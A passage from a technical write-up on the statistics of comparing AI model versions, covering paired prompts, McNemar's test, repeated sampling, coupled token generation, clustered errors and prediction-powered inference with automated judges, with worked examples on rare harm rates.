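| 0.75% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 3,130 |
| 0.995% | 0.495% | 0.005% | 4,670 |

In the top row, every flip is an improvement. In the bottom row, the two versions' failures are unrelated, so the evaluator needs as many prompts as with separate samples. The flip rate can't be smaller than the difference in failure rates, so pairing can save at most two thirds of the prompts here.

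Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce the required sample size more when the shift is smaller. If every flip is an improvement, halving the difference doubles the number of prompts needed, whereas with separate samples that number roughly quadruples. In practice, a new version usually improves on some prompts and gets worse on others, and those opposing flips don't disappear as the net difference shrinks. The table below starts from an old harm rate of 1.0% and compares the ideal case with one in which 0.5% of prompts flip regardless of the net change.

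| New rate | Separate prompts | Same prompts, 0.5% flip | Same prompts, every flip an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,670 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 0.75% | 21,800 | 6,270 | 3,130 |
| 0.9% | 147,700 | 39,240 | 7,840 |

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes in 1947. It uses only the flips, which are the prompts where one version's response is harmful and the other's isn't. If the versions are equally harmful, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so the evaluator calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. If every flip is an improvement, six are enough for significance at the usual 5% level (two-sided p = 3.1%), but five are not (p = 6.25%). With many flips, the evaluator can instead square the difference between the two counts, divide by their sum, and call the result significant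 if it exceeds 3.84.

In the best case for pairing, 1,560 prompts produce only about eight flips. The exact test still detects the fall about 79% of the time, but a couple of labeling errors can change the result. Eight improvements and no deteriorations give a p-value of 0.8%. If the judge wrongly labels two harmless responses from the new version as harmful, the split becomes eight to two and the p-value rises to 11%. Label accuracy therefore matters more when pairing is used to reduce the number of prompts.

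The prompts on which the versions agree still affect the size of the difference, because they count toward the total. A net improvement of eight prompts is about half a percentage point in a test of 1,560 prompts, but only 0.008 percentage points in a test of 100,000.

### Flip rates in accuracy tests

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model makes it less accurate. Compression stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it costs less to run, and the loss in accuracy is often a fraction of a percentage point. They ran the small open model Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 test items from six benchmarks and used a one-sided version of the test, which detects only losses.

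The first comparisons used set-ups that should have given identical answers. Running the same command twice flipped 1.3% of the items between right and wrong. Changing the software, the type of processor or the number of processors flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Answers flipped even at temperature zero because computers round at every step, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. The flips went almost equally in both directions, and the test detected no significant loss in any of these set-ups.

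A high flip rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has become worse. Two of the compressed models had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but one had unchanged accuracy while the other lost 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002).

They highlight the detection of a 0.3-point loss in a compressed version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B, tested on 20,282 items. Compression turned 453 right answers into wrong ones and 395 wrong answers into right ones. The paired standard error was 0.14 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would have given a standard error of about 0.49 points, so pairing reduced the variance by a factor of nearly 12.

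However, this detection was marginal, with a one-sided p-value of 2.5%, and a two-sided test would have just missed significance. Kübler and colleagues also combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three gave a p-value below 5%, which allows more false alarms than a single test.

Pairing saves less when the models are less alike. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) re-analysed public records for five open models of similar size from three developers on four benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons. Tests on separate samples needed a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as paired tests, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 1.60 to 2.75 times. The factor is close to $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores, so the median corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. To check the recommended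 sample sizes, Kotawala drew random subsets of those sizes from three of the comparisons, and the paired test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the subsets.

Wang found a similar result in more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On most tests, the variance of a paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score, which is half the variance that separate samples would give.

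Kotawala also warns about a shortcut for planning paired tests, which multiplies the sample size for separate samples by $1-\rho$. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, separate samples need about 1,470 prompts per version, and the shortcut gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right. But Kotawala reports that a standard textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr give 736 for separate samples, which the shortcut reduces to 515. The figure of 736 allows for the variance of only one model, and a test with 515 prompts would have about 50% power instead of 80%. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations have made this mistake, but evaluators can check their own calculator by entering the same example.

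Kübler, Kotawala and Wang all studied right and wrong answers, so most of the evidence on pairing concerns accuracy, and the savings may not carry over to safety. Models often answer about half of a benchmark's questions correctly, and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Harmful responses are much rarer, and developers may train a new version on the prompts where the old one failed. In the example where the rate of harmful responses falls from 1.0% to 0.5%, pairing would match the median saving in Kotawala's comparisons only if about four fifths of the new version's harmful responses were to prompts where the old version's response was also harmful. Paired tests of refusal would be a better guide to whether this happens.

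### Removing prompts that never flip

Because agreeing prompts don't affect McNemar's test, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip. They tried this on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult questions. They asked Llama-3.1 8B each question ten times at a low temperature, and found 5,604 questions, or 47%, that it got right every time or wrong every time. Removing these kept 86% of the flips that one compressed model produced and 89% of the flips from another. (The flip rates they give for the reduced set imply a slightly smaller cut, of 43%.)

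The smaller test has no more power than the full one, but each run requires about 5,600 fewer generated answers. Finding the questions took about 120,000 answers, so the filter reduces the total only after more than 21 versions have been tested. Kübler and colleagues propose it for developers who compare many compressed versions of one model.

On a safety test, this filter could hide new failures. A prompt with a 5% chance of drawing a harmful response has a 60% chance of drawing none in ten runs. If most prompts draw only safe responses in all ten runs, the filter removes most of the test, including any prompts that the old version handles safely and the new one does not. It keeps the prompts on which the old version sometimes fails, which have the most room for improvement, so the new version would look safer than it is.

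### Several responses per prompt

Pairing removes only prompt noise. Let $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be the probabilities that a prompt draws a harmful response from each version. If each version generates $K$ independent responses to every prompt, and the evaluator averages the labels before subtracting, the variance per prompt is

$$\operatorname{Var}(h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}})+\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{new}}(1-h_{\text{new}})]+\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{old}}(1-h_{\text{old}})]}{K}$$

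The first term is the prompt noise that remains after pairing. It is small if the same prompts are risky for both versions. The second is generation noise, which pairing leaves unchanged because the two versions' responses to each prompt are sampled independently.

For rare harms, the limit on what prompt information can explain therefore applies to pairing too. If each prompt has at most a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response from either version, pairing can at best reduce the 4,670 prompts in the worked example to about 4,390. Even this reduction requires the unusual population described earlier, where all the risk is in one prompt in ten, and those prompts draw harmful responses 10% of the time from the old version and 5% of the time from the new one.

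Sampling each prompt repeatedly reduces the rest of the noise. In the same population, ten responses per prompt lower the number of prompts needed from 4,390 to about 500. The total number of responses rises slightly, to about 5,000 per version, so repetition reduces the number of prompts needed but not the number of responses to generate and label.

Wang measured the two kinds of noise on several accuracy tests and found that generation noise is usually the larger one after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was:

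| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one response per problem | 11 points |
| Separate samples, averaged responses | 8 points |
| Pairing, one response per problem | 8 points |
| Pairing and averaged responses | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because each removes noise that the other leaves. The benefit can be even greater when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the software-engineering test SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from generation noise was about six times that from prompt noise. In a paired comparison with one response per problem, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive saved models raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

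The balance between generation noise and prompt noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of code comprehension, Wang found that generation noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore left less noise for averaging to remove, as Miller had warned. Wang notes that all these data come from tests of correctness and that the pattern may differ on other kinds of tests.

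Whether repetition is worthwhile depends on what a new prompt costs. If new prompts are free, one response per prompt is best, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows for a related estimate. Otherwise the best number of repeats is

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{\text{generation variance}}{\text{prompt variance}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of a response}}}$$

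where the cost of a response includes its label and, in a paired test, covers one response from each version. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates the ratio of variances at 0.28 for single models on coding tests, so repetition starts to pay when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 responses. Prompt noise also dominates in an unpaired analysis of the multiple-choice test MMLU by Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, where differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance.

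Pairing can reverse this balance. In the population where one prompt in ten is risky, generation variance is about 61 times the prompt variance that remains after pairing. If a new prompt costs as much as one labelled response from each version, the best design collects about eight responses per prompt from each version. Its total cost is 37% lower than that of a single-response design with the same precision. An evaluator can estimate the variance ratio from a small pilot with several responses to each prompt.

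### Sharing random numbers between versions

The evaluator can also make the generation noise of the two versions cancel by using the same random numbers for both, which is called coupled generation. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible token and uses a random number to pick one. With the same random numbers, the two versions pick the same token if their probabilities are identical, and usually do so if their probabilities differ slightly.

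When the two versions share random numbers, each still produces every response with its usual probability, so the expected difference in harm rates does not change. The variance of the paired difference falls by twice the average covariance between the two versions' harm labels on the same prompt. This covariance is zero when the versions use separate random numbers.

Sharing random numbers between versions can help most where ordinary pairing doesn't. Suppose every prompt has a 1.0% chance of drawing a harmful response from the old version and a 0.5% chance from the new one. If the versions generate responses independently, the test needs 4,670 prompts with or without pairing. Now suppose a random number between 0 and 1 decides each outcome, and the response is harmful if the number is below 0.010 for the old version or 0.005 for the new one. If both versions use the same number for each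 prompt, their outcomes differ only when the old response is harmful and the new one is not, and 1,560 prompts are enough.

Real responses involve hundreds of random choices, and once the two versions' responses diverge, sharing random numbers may do little to keep the outcomes similar. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) proved that coupling, which gives both models the same random numbers, reduces variance for one-token answers when only two answers are possible or when the models are sufficiently similar. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, coupling reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. They expect it to work best for closely related models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning.

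Coupling requires control over the random numbers and a shared vocabulary of tokens, so a developer can use it more easily than an outside evaluator. It is also less suitable when a judge picks the better of two responses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues showed that coupling can then change the win rates themselves, and even the ranking of three or more models.

A related method avoids labeling responses when both versions give exactly the same one, because the two labels must be equal and cancel in the difference. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of coupling that makes identical responses as common as possible. It draws a response from the old model and reuses it for the new one with a probability that depends on how likely each model was to write it. Otherwise, it draws a replacement in a way that preserves the new model's usual probabilities.

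One re-analysis compared two small models with lightly updated versions of themselves. A simple cache already avoids scoring the same response twice. Leaving out the scores that cancel when both versions give the same response removed a further 56% of the scoring for one model and 90% for the other, and the estimated difference was the same as with full scoring. An evaluator who also wants each version's own harm rate would still need the omitted scores. The scores in these experiments were general quality ratings from automated judges. Larger updates would produce fewer identical responses and so save less scoring.

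### Related prompts

The formulas so far assume independent prompts. For families of related prompts, the evaluator should use clustered standard errors, which treat each family as a unit. For a paired comparison, Miller gives a formula equivalent to

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\bar D)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within family $c$. Unrelated deviations partly cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but if the new version improves on a whole family together, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. For single models, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

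Pairing removes the part of this resemblance that affects both versions equally. If every prompt in a family is difficult for both, $D$ is zero for every one of those prompts. If the difference between versions tends to vary between families, that variation remains.

Kotawala measured this on MMLU-Pro for the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, treating the test's 14 subjects as clusters. The median correlation of the paired differences within a subject was only 0.001, but with about 860 questions per subject, even that nearly doubles the required sample. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, most of the gap came from particular subjects, and the requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621, more than the test contains. The test was too small for six of the nine pairs, compared with four when clustering was ignored. Planning to check the results repeatedly as they arrive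 would also roughly double the requirement.

The right correction depends on the population the evaluator cares about. Clustering by subject treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set. If the evaluator only wants to know about these 14, in known proportions, the subjects are strata, and differences between them add no sampling error. The case for clustering is clearer when prompts share a template, since real users phrase their requests in many other ways. Kotawala found that the number of unresolved pairs ranged from five to all nine under other plausible groupings, so evaluators should choose the clusters before they see the results.

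### Why the gains do not add

The variance reductions from different methods usually do not multiply. If pairing alone halves the variance and adjusting for prompt category alone also halves it, using both will usually leave more than a quarter of the variance, because pairing already cancels much of what the category predicts.

For an auxiliary signal $X$, the best multiple in a paired comparison depends on

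$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,D)=\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y_{\text{new}})-\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y_{\text{old}})$$

If the signal predicts harm equally well in both versions, the two covariances cancel and the best multiple is zero. Adjustment then removes no variance, even if the signal predicts harm strongly.

In the previous section's refusal test, adjusting for two groups of prompts, refused 90% and 10% of the time, reduced the number of prompts needed per version from about 9,800 to about 3,500. If the new version refuses both groups 2 percentage points less often, pairing achieves the same reduction. Using pairing and adjustment together still requires about 3,500 prompts, rather than the roughly 1,270 expected from multiplying the two reductions, because both methods remove the same noise.

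Adjusting for a prompt category helps if the difference between versions varies by category, though often very little. Suppose the harm rate halves on every type of prompt, from 4% to 2% on weapons prompts and from 0.67% to 0.33% on the rest. In a test with 3,130 paired prompts, adjusting for the weapons category would give the same precision with about eight fewer prompts.

An auxiliary signal adds much to a paired test only if it predicts where the versions differ. Prompt features known to be affected by the latest round of training might do this. A judge's scores for the two responses are more promising, because the difference between them can also reflect what each version happened to generate.

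## Experiments that combine a few human labels with many automated scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines an automated judge's scores for many responses with human labels for a small random sample. The evaluator uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error and correct for it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023 and a tuned form, PPI++, the same year. In tests on chatbot preferences and machine translation, good judges have mostly reduced the number of human labels needed by 5% to 25%. For rare harms, the reduction depends heavily on how often the judge flags harmless responses.

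### The method step by step

To estimate the harm rate of one version, an evaluator:

1. collects the version's responses to a large random sample of prompts and has the judge score all of them;
2. picks $n$ of these responses at random for gold labels, which leaves $N$ responses with only a judge's score;
3. averages the judge's scores over the $N$ unlabelled responses;
4. averages the gold label minus the judge's score over the $n$ labelled responses, which measures the judge's error;
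5. adds the two averages.

With $Y$ for the gold label and $F$ for the judge's score, the estimate is

$$\hat r_{\text{PPI}}=\bar F_N+(\bar Y_n-\bar F_n)$$

The tuned form gives the judge's scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat r_\lambda=\bar Y_n-\lambda(\bar F_n-\bar F_N)$$

This is the control-variate estimator again. The judge's score is the auxiliary signal, and its average over the unlabelled responses replaces the known mean. A weight of 0 removes the judge's score from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI estimator.

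Suppose the judge flags 1.8% of 20,000 unlabelled responses. In a random sample of 2,000 others, it flags 2.0% and experts find 1.1% harmful. The labelled sample contains slightly too many flagged responses, so it probably also contains too many harmful ones. With a weight of 0.44 on the difference in flag rates, the estimated rate of harmful responses is 1.1% − 0.44 × 0.2%, or about 1.01%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the variance of this kind of estimate. For a single version it is

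$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_\lambda)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(Y,F)+\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}+\frac{\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(F)}{N}$$

The best weight is $\operatorname{Cov}(Y,F)/[(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(F)]$, which leaves a variance of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's score and the gold label. The share of gold labels saved is therefore close to $\rho^2$ if the evaluator has many more scored responses than labelled ones.

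If the two versions answer separate prompts, the evaluator applies the method to each version, using a separate weight for each, and subtracts one result from the other. If both versions answer the same prompts, the evaluator can apply the method once to the per-prompt differences, where $Y$ is the difference between the two gold labels and $F$ is the difference between the two judge scores.

### Why a biased judge does not bias the estimate

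If the evaluator picks the labelled responses at random, the judge's scores have the same expected average among labelled and unlabelled responses, however inaccurate the judge is, so the correction averages zero. A judge that flags twice as many responses as it should does so in both groups, and the excess cancels on average. Its mistakes still reduce precision, because they weaken the correlation between its scores and the gold label.

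Gao and colleagues tested this on machine translation records, treating all the human scores for each pair of translation systems as the truth. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 translated passages with human scores and 800 without. One of their judges was GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate translations. Intervals from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow, and only about 30% of them contained the true difference, instead of the intended 95%. With PPI, close to 95% of the intervals contained it, and they were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

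The guarantee fails if the evaluator labels only the responses that the judge flags. If the true harm rate is 1% and the judge misses a fifth of harmful responses, the evaluator would measure a rate of only 0.8%, even with perfect labels, because no one would label the harmful responses that the judge missed. The evaluator also needs labels from each version's responses, because the judge's error rate on the old version may not hold for the new one.

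An evaluator can give some responses a higher chance of selection, provided the analysis accounts for it. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend PPI to platforms that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. They weight each vote in inverse proportion to its probability of selection, so a comparison with a 10% chance gets five times the weight of one with a 50% chance. In their synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision, partly by comparing cheaper models more often. They also prove that some random sampling has to continue unless the judge is perfect. Their experiments rank models by human preference and do not measure safety.

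Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled responses. The judge would then fit those responses better than the rest, and the measured error would be too small. Arawjo recommends developing the judge on a separate set of labels.

Judge scores need the correction even when they agree closely with human labels. In Arawjo's simulations of two groups with no true difference, tests on raw judge scores often found one. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false alarm rate was highest when the agreement statistic was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect, probably because an accurate judge adds little noise, which makes a small consistent bias easier to detect. In one scenario with yes-or-no labels, the false alarm rate was about 37% even though Cohen's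 kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) was 0.81.

### How much a judge can reveal about rare harms

For a judge that answers yes or no, the correlation follows from three numbers: the true harm rate $r$, the sensitivity, and the specificity. The judge flags a share $p$ of all responses, where

$$p=r\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-r)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The probability that a response is both harmful and flagged is $r$ times the sensitivity. Subtracting $rp$ gives the covariance, which simplifies to $r(1-r)J$, where $J$ is Youden's J, the sensitivity plus the specificity minus one. The variances of the gold label and the judge's label are $r(1-r)$ and $p(1-p)$. The squared correlation is therefore

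$$\rho^2=\frac{[r(1-r)J]^2}{r(1-r)\,p(1-p)}=\frac{r(1-r)J^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The table applies the formula to three judges that each detect 80% of harmful responses. The last two columns give the variance with unlimited judge scores, as a multiple of the variance from gold labels alone.

| Harm rate | Specificity | Responses flagged | Squared correlation | Best weight | Variance with best weight | Variance with weight 1 |
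|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 4.97 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 27.5% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The judges in the second and third rows are equally accurate, but the first of these saves 10% of the gold labels and the other saves 59%. At a harm rate of 1%, there are 99 harmless responses for every harmful one, so a judge that wrongly flags 5% of the harmless responses produces about six false alarms for each harmful response it detects. The judge in the second row still agrees with the gold label on 95% of responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99% and save no gold labels.

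The last column shows why tuning matters for safety tests. Untuned PPI multiplies the variance by nearly five in the second case, and even with the 99%-specificity judge, the estimate is 20% more variable than with gold labels alone. For common outcomes, a weight of 1 does little harm.

For a fall in the harm rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, the judge becomes less informative as harm becomes rarer. With a specificity of 0.99, its squared correlation is 0.35 for the old version but 0.23 for the new one. These are the gold labels needed per version with separate samples and a sensitivity of 0.8:

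| Judge's specificity | Gold labels per version |
|---|---|
| No judge | 4,670 |
| 0.95 | 4,270 |
| 0.99 | 3,230 |
| 0.999 | 1,470 |

These figures assume unlimited judge scores. With ten scored responses for every labelled one, the judge with 99% specificity would reduce the requirement to about 3,360 gold labels per version, plus 33,600 further judge-scored responses. The reduction is much larger for a common outcome. Detecting a fall in refusal rate from 30% to 28% takes about 8,080 gold labels per version without a judge, and about 3,300 with the judge from the third case.

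For rare harms, $\rho^2$ is roughly the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. Making a judge stricter can therefore increase $\rho^2$. At a 1% harm rate, a judge that detects only half of harmful responses but wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones has a $\rho^2$ of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Making a judge stricter helps only up to a point, because $\rho^2$ can't be much higher than the sensitivity when harm is rare.

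Even so, at a 1% harm rate, the judge with 99% specificity saves 35% of the gold labels. At the same rate, knowing each prompt's exact chance of drawing a harmful response could save at most 9%, if no prompt's chance exceeds 10%.

### Savings measured on human preferences

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) tested the control-variate form of this method, which they call Control Variates Evaluation, in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*. They estimated win rates, or how often people prefer one model's response to another's. The human label is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and the automated judge predicts this label from the same two responses.

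They used two public collections of human votes. Chatbot Arena has about 33,000 votes on responses from 20 models, and MT Bench has about 3,360 on responses from six. The judges were GPT-4 and three reward models, which are smaller models trained to score responses by how much people would like them. For each pair of models with at least 100 votes, Zhou and colleagues calculated the squared correlation between the judge's prediction and the human vote. The averages over pairs were:

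| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

The predicted savings matched the real ones. Zhou and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on random subsets of the votes and measured its error. With the off-the-shelf Skywork judge, for example, the combined method reached the same error as human votes alone with about 8% fewer votes. The weight came from the same votes as the estimate, which in theory introduces a small bias, but they found it negligible. (Squared correlations from small samples are slightly too high on average, by up to about one percentage point with 100 votes, so the true savings may be a little lower.)

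The fine-tuning result is useful for developers, who often have human labels for earlier versions and can fine-tune a judge on them to make it more informative about a new version. Zhou and colleagues trained each judge on votes about all models except one, then tested it on comparisons involving the omitted model. The saving rose by at least five percentage points in every case and nearly tripled for Skywork-8B on Chatbot Arena.

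The same method can also reduce calls to an expensive judge. When Zhou and colleagues treated GPT-4's verdicts as the gold labels, using the small GRM-2B model saved 22.8% of the GPT-4 calls on Chatbot Arena. The result is then an unbiased estimate of GPT-4's verdicts, including their errors.

All of these comparisons measure general preference rather than a harm rate, although voters may sometimes have preferred a response because it was safer. Win rates near 50% are also much easier for a judge than outcomes that occur 1% of the time.

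### Why savings shrink when the comparison is paired

Gao and colleagues studied six datasets from annual machine-translation competitions, each with 11 to 17 systems and about 1,100 to 1,960 passages. They could apply PPI to the difference between two systems' scores on each passage because every system translated the same passages. They calculated the saving for 25 to 35 automatic metrics per dataset, averaged over all pairs of systems.

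In the five datasets that involve English, the best metric reduced the number of human scores needed by between 9% and 19%. Poor metrics reduced it very little. BLEU, an old measure of word overlap with a reference translation, reduced it by 1.4% or less in four of the five.

A metric can rank systems well and still save few human labels. On translation from English to Chinese, GEMBA-MQM had a correlation of 0.97 with human scores when both were averaged over each system's output, but it saved only 9% of the labels, half as many as the best metric. Averaging over a thousand passages removes most of a metric's random errors, whereas the saving depends on how well the metric predicts the human score on individual passages. A developer who chooses a judge because it ranks past versions correctly may therefore miss the one that would save the most labels.

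The metrics were also worse at predicting differences between systems than at predicting individual scores. On Chinese-to-English translation, the average correlation was 0.34 for single scores and 0.17 for differences, which corresponds to savings of roughly 12% and 3%. Across the six datasets, the correlation was weaker for differences in 70% to 96% of cases. Much of the variation a metric detects comes from some passages being harder to translate than others, and pairing already cancels that variation.

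A similar loss occurs with rare harms. Suppose the harm rate falls from 1.0% to 0.5%, every flip is an improvement, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99. If its mistakes on the two versions are independent, the squared correlation between the judge's differences and the true differences is only 0.12. The number of prompts that need gold labels for both responses then falls by 12%, from 1,560 to about 1,370, compared with a 31% reduction for separate samples. The reduction is smaller because true differences are rarer than harmful responses, and a mistaken flag on either response can create a false difference. It would be larger if something in the prompt caused many of the mistakes, because the judge would then tend to flag both responses and the errors would cancel.

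Pairing was still worthwhile with PPI. In Gao and colleagues' data, using separate passages for the two systems increased the variance of the PPI estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With human scores alone, the increase was 16% to 181%, so PPI made pairing only slightly less valuable.

### Small numbers of gold labels

PPI's standard errors rely on large samples and can be too small when there are few labels. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons with no true difference, 800 unlabelled items and a false alarm rate that should have been 5%. With 20 labelled items and a correlation of 0.7 between judge and human differences, the standard PPI test gave false alarms 10.4% of the time for normally distributed data and 12.3% for data with more extreme values. The false alarm rate of a test on the human labels alone never exceeded 5.9%.

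When the test used the true variances and covariance, the rate returned to about 5% or slightly below. Most of the excess therefore came from estimating these quantities from 20 labels. A better judge increased the excess because the test then relied more heavily on the estimates. An evaluator who has results from an earlier comparison can take the weight from them, which removes one of the estimates.

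Gao and colleagues also offer a permutation test that kept the false alarm rate near 5%. It subtracts the average judge difference, then randomly reverses the sign of each item's human and judge differences together and recalculates the estimate. This is repeated many times, and the observed result is significant if few of the reversed datasets give one at least as large. The test assumes that the human and judge differences are jointly symmetric around their averages, which may not hold if the judge wrongly flags one version much more often than the other.

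Arawjo's software package, evalstats, is designed for small evaluations. It applies PPI to nine common statistical tests and moderates the weight when few labels are available to estimate it. Arawjo ran about 3.7 million simulated comparisons with no true difference, using many kinds of judge bias, and the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 gold labels per version, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

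To express the benefit of a judge, Arawjo asks how many human labels alone would give the same power. In large samples the answer is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}}$$

In the simulations, a squared correlation of 0.4 between judge scores and human labels made each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge, and 0.6 made it as informative as about 2.3. At 0.2, the gain was as low as 6%. Arawjo therefore recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge whose squared correlation is below 0.2.

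By this rule, the judge with 95% specificity is well worth using at a 30% harm rate (0.59) but not at a 1% harm rate (0.10). Raising its specificity to 99% increases the value at the 1% harm rate to 0.35, which is useful but short of the target. Nearly all the judges that Zhou and Gao and their colleagues tested would also fall below 0.2. But the threshold seems too strict for a large safety test. With thousands of gold labels, the evaluator can estimate the weight fairly well, and a 10% saving is worth having if the judge has already scored the responses.

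The minimum of 30 labels is far too low for rare harms. At a harm rate of 1%, 30 random responses have a 74% chance of including no harmful ones. The standard formula then sets the weight to zero and gives an estimated harm rate of zero with a standard error of zero. Even 300 labeled responses would include only about three harmful ones from which to estimate the weight.

One of Arawjo's examples shows how a small labelled sample can help when the outcome is common. A developer tests whether new instructions improve the writing style of an AI interview coach on 60 simulated sessions, with scores out of 25. The judge gives longer responses higher scores, and the new instructions make responses shorter. The judge's raw scores show no clear difference (−0.08 points, interval −1.15 to 0.98). After correction with 15 human labels per condition, the new instructions score 1.43 points higher, with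 an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true difference in the simulation was 1.5. Arawjo's other examples include classifying support tickets and grading students' written discussions, but none measures refusals, harmful completions or deception.

### Comparisons as an auxiliary signal

Evaluations can also use signals other than a judge's verdict on the response. In *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the tested model's own ability to compare solutions. They show it pairs of solutions written by other models and record which it prefers, because a model that can't solve a mathematics problem may still recognise the better of two attempts.

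They then train a predictor $\tau(x,z)$ of whether the model answers problem $x$ correctly, given the comparison result $z$. They generate many more comparisons for the same problem and average the predictions to get $m(x)$. The adjusted accuracy is the average of

$$Y-\tau(x,z)+m(x)$$

The two added terms cancel in expectation because $m(x)$ is the average of $\tau(x,z)$ over possible comparisons. Dong and colleagues train the predictor on one part of the data and apply it to another to avoid fitting and testing on the same problems. For a test with only 30 problems, they instead use an existing language model to predict correctness.

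They prove that this estimator has the lowest possible variance in their setting, and that it improves on plain accuracy if the comparison provides information about correctness beyond what the problem itself provides. They argue that this condition holds because the same model makes the comparison and writes the answer. But if a fixed model does these in separate runs with independent randomness, the results are independent given the problem. The comparison would then provide information about how difficult the problem is for the model, but not about whether this particular answer is correct, so the estimator would not improve on plain accuracy. A comparison that includes the answer under test would avoid this.

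Dong and colleagues report more precise estimates and more reliable rankings on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and GSM8K, which test scientific and mathematical reasoning. A safety version of their method could ask a judge whether the new response is more harmful than a reference response to the same prompt, but they did not test one.

### Borrowing information from earlier rounds

All the methods so far need new labels, votes or known answers for the version under test. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a company that has expert labels from earlier rounds but only cheap labels from less specialised workers for its new version.

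HERO first uses the earlier rounds to estimate each worker's sensitivity and specificity. Because experts checked only some of the items in those rounds, it alternates between estimating the probability that each unchecked item is positive and updating the workers' error rates. It then finds the rate of positives in the new round that best explains the workers' labels, given those error rates. Unlike a majority vote, this gives reliable workers more influence.

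The second step is a control variate. HERO takes a signal available in both rounds, such as the wording of the prompts, and corrects for any difference between its average in the new round and its average in the larger historical data.

Ruan and colleagues tested HERO on two datasets from a company that evaluates models for generating 3D objects. In the first, an older and a newer version generated objects from the same 532 prompts. Three workers checked each object for a defect, and an expert checked a random 10%. The newer version's true defect rate was about 24%.

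| Method | Average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation |
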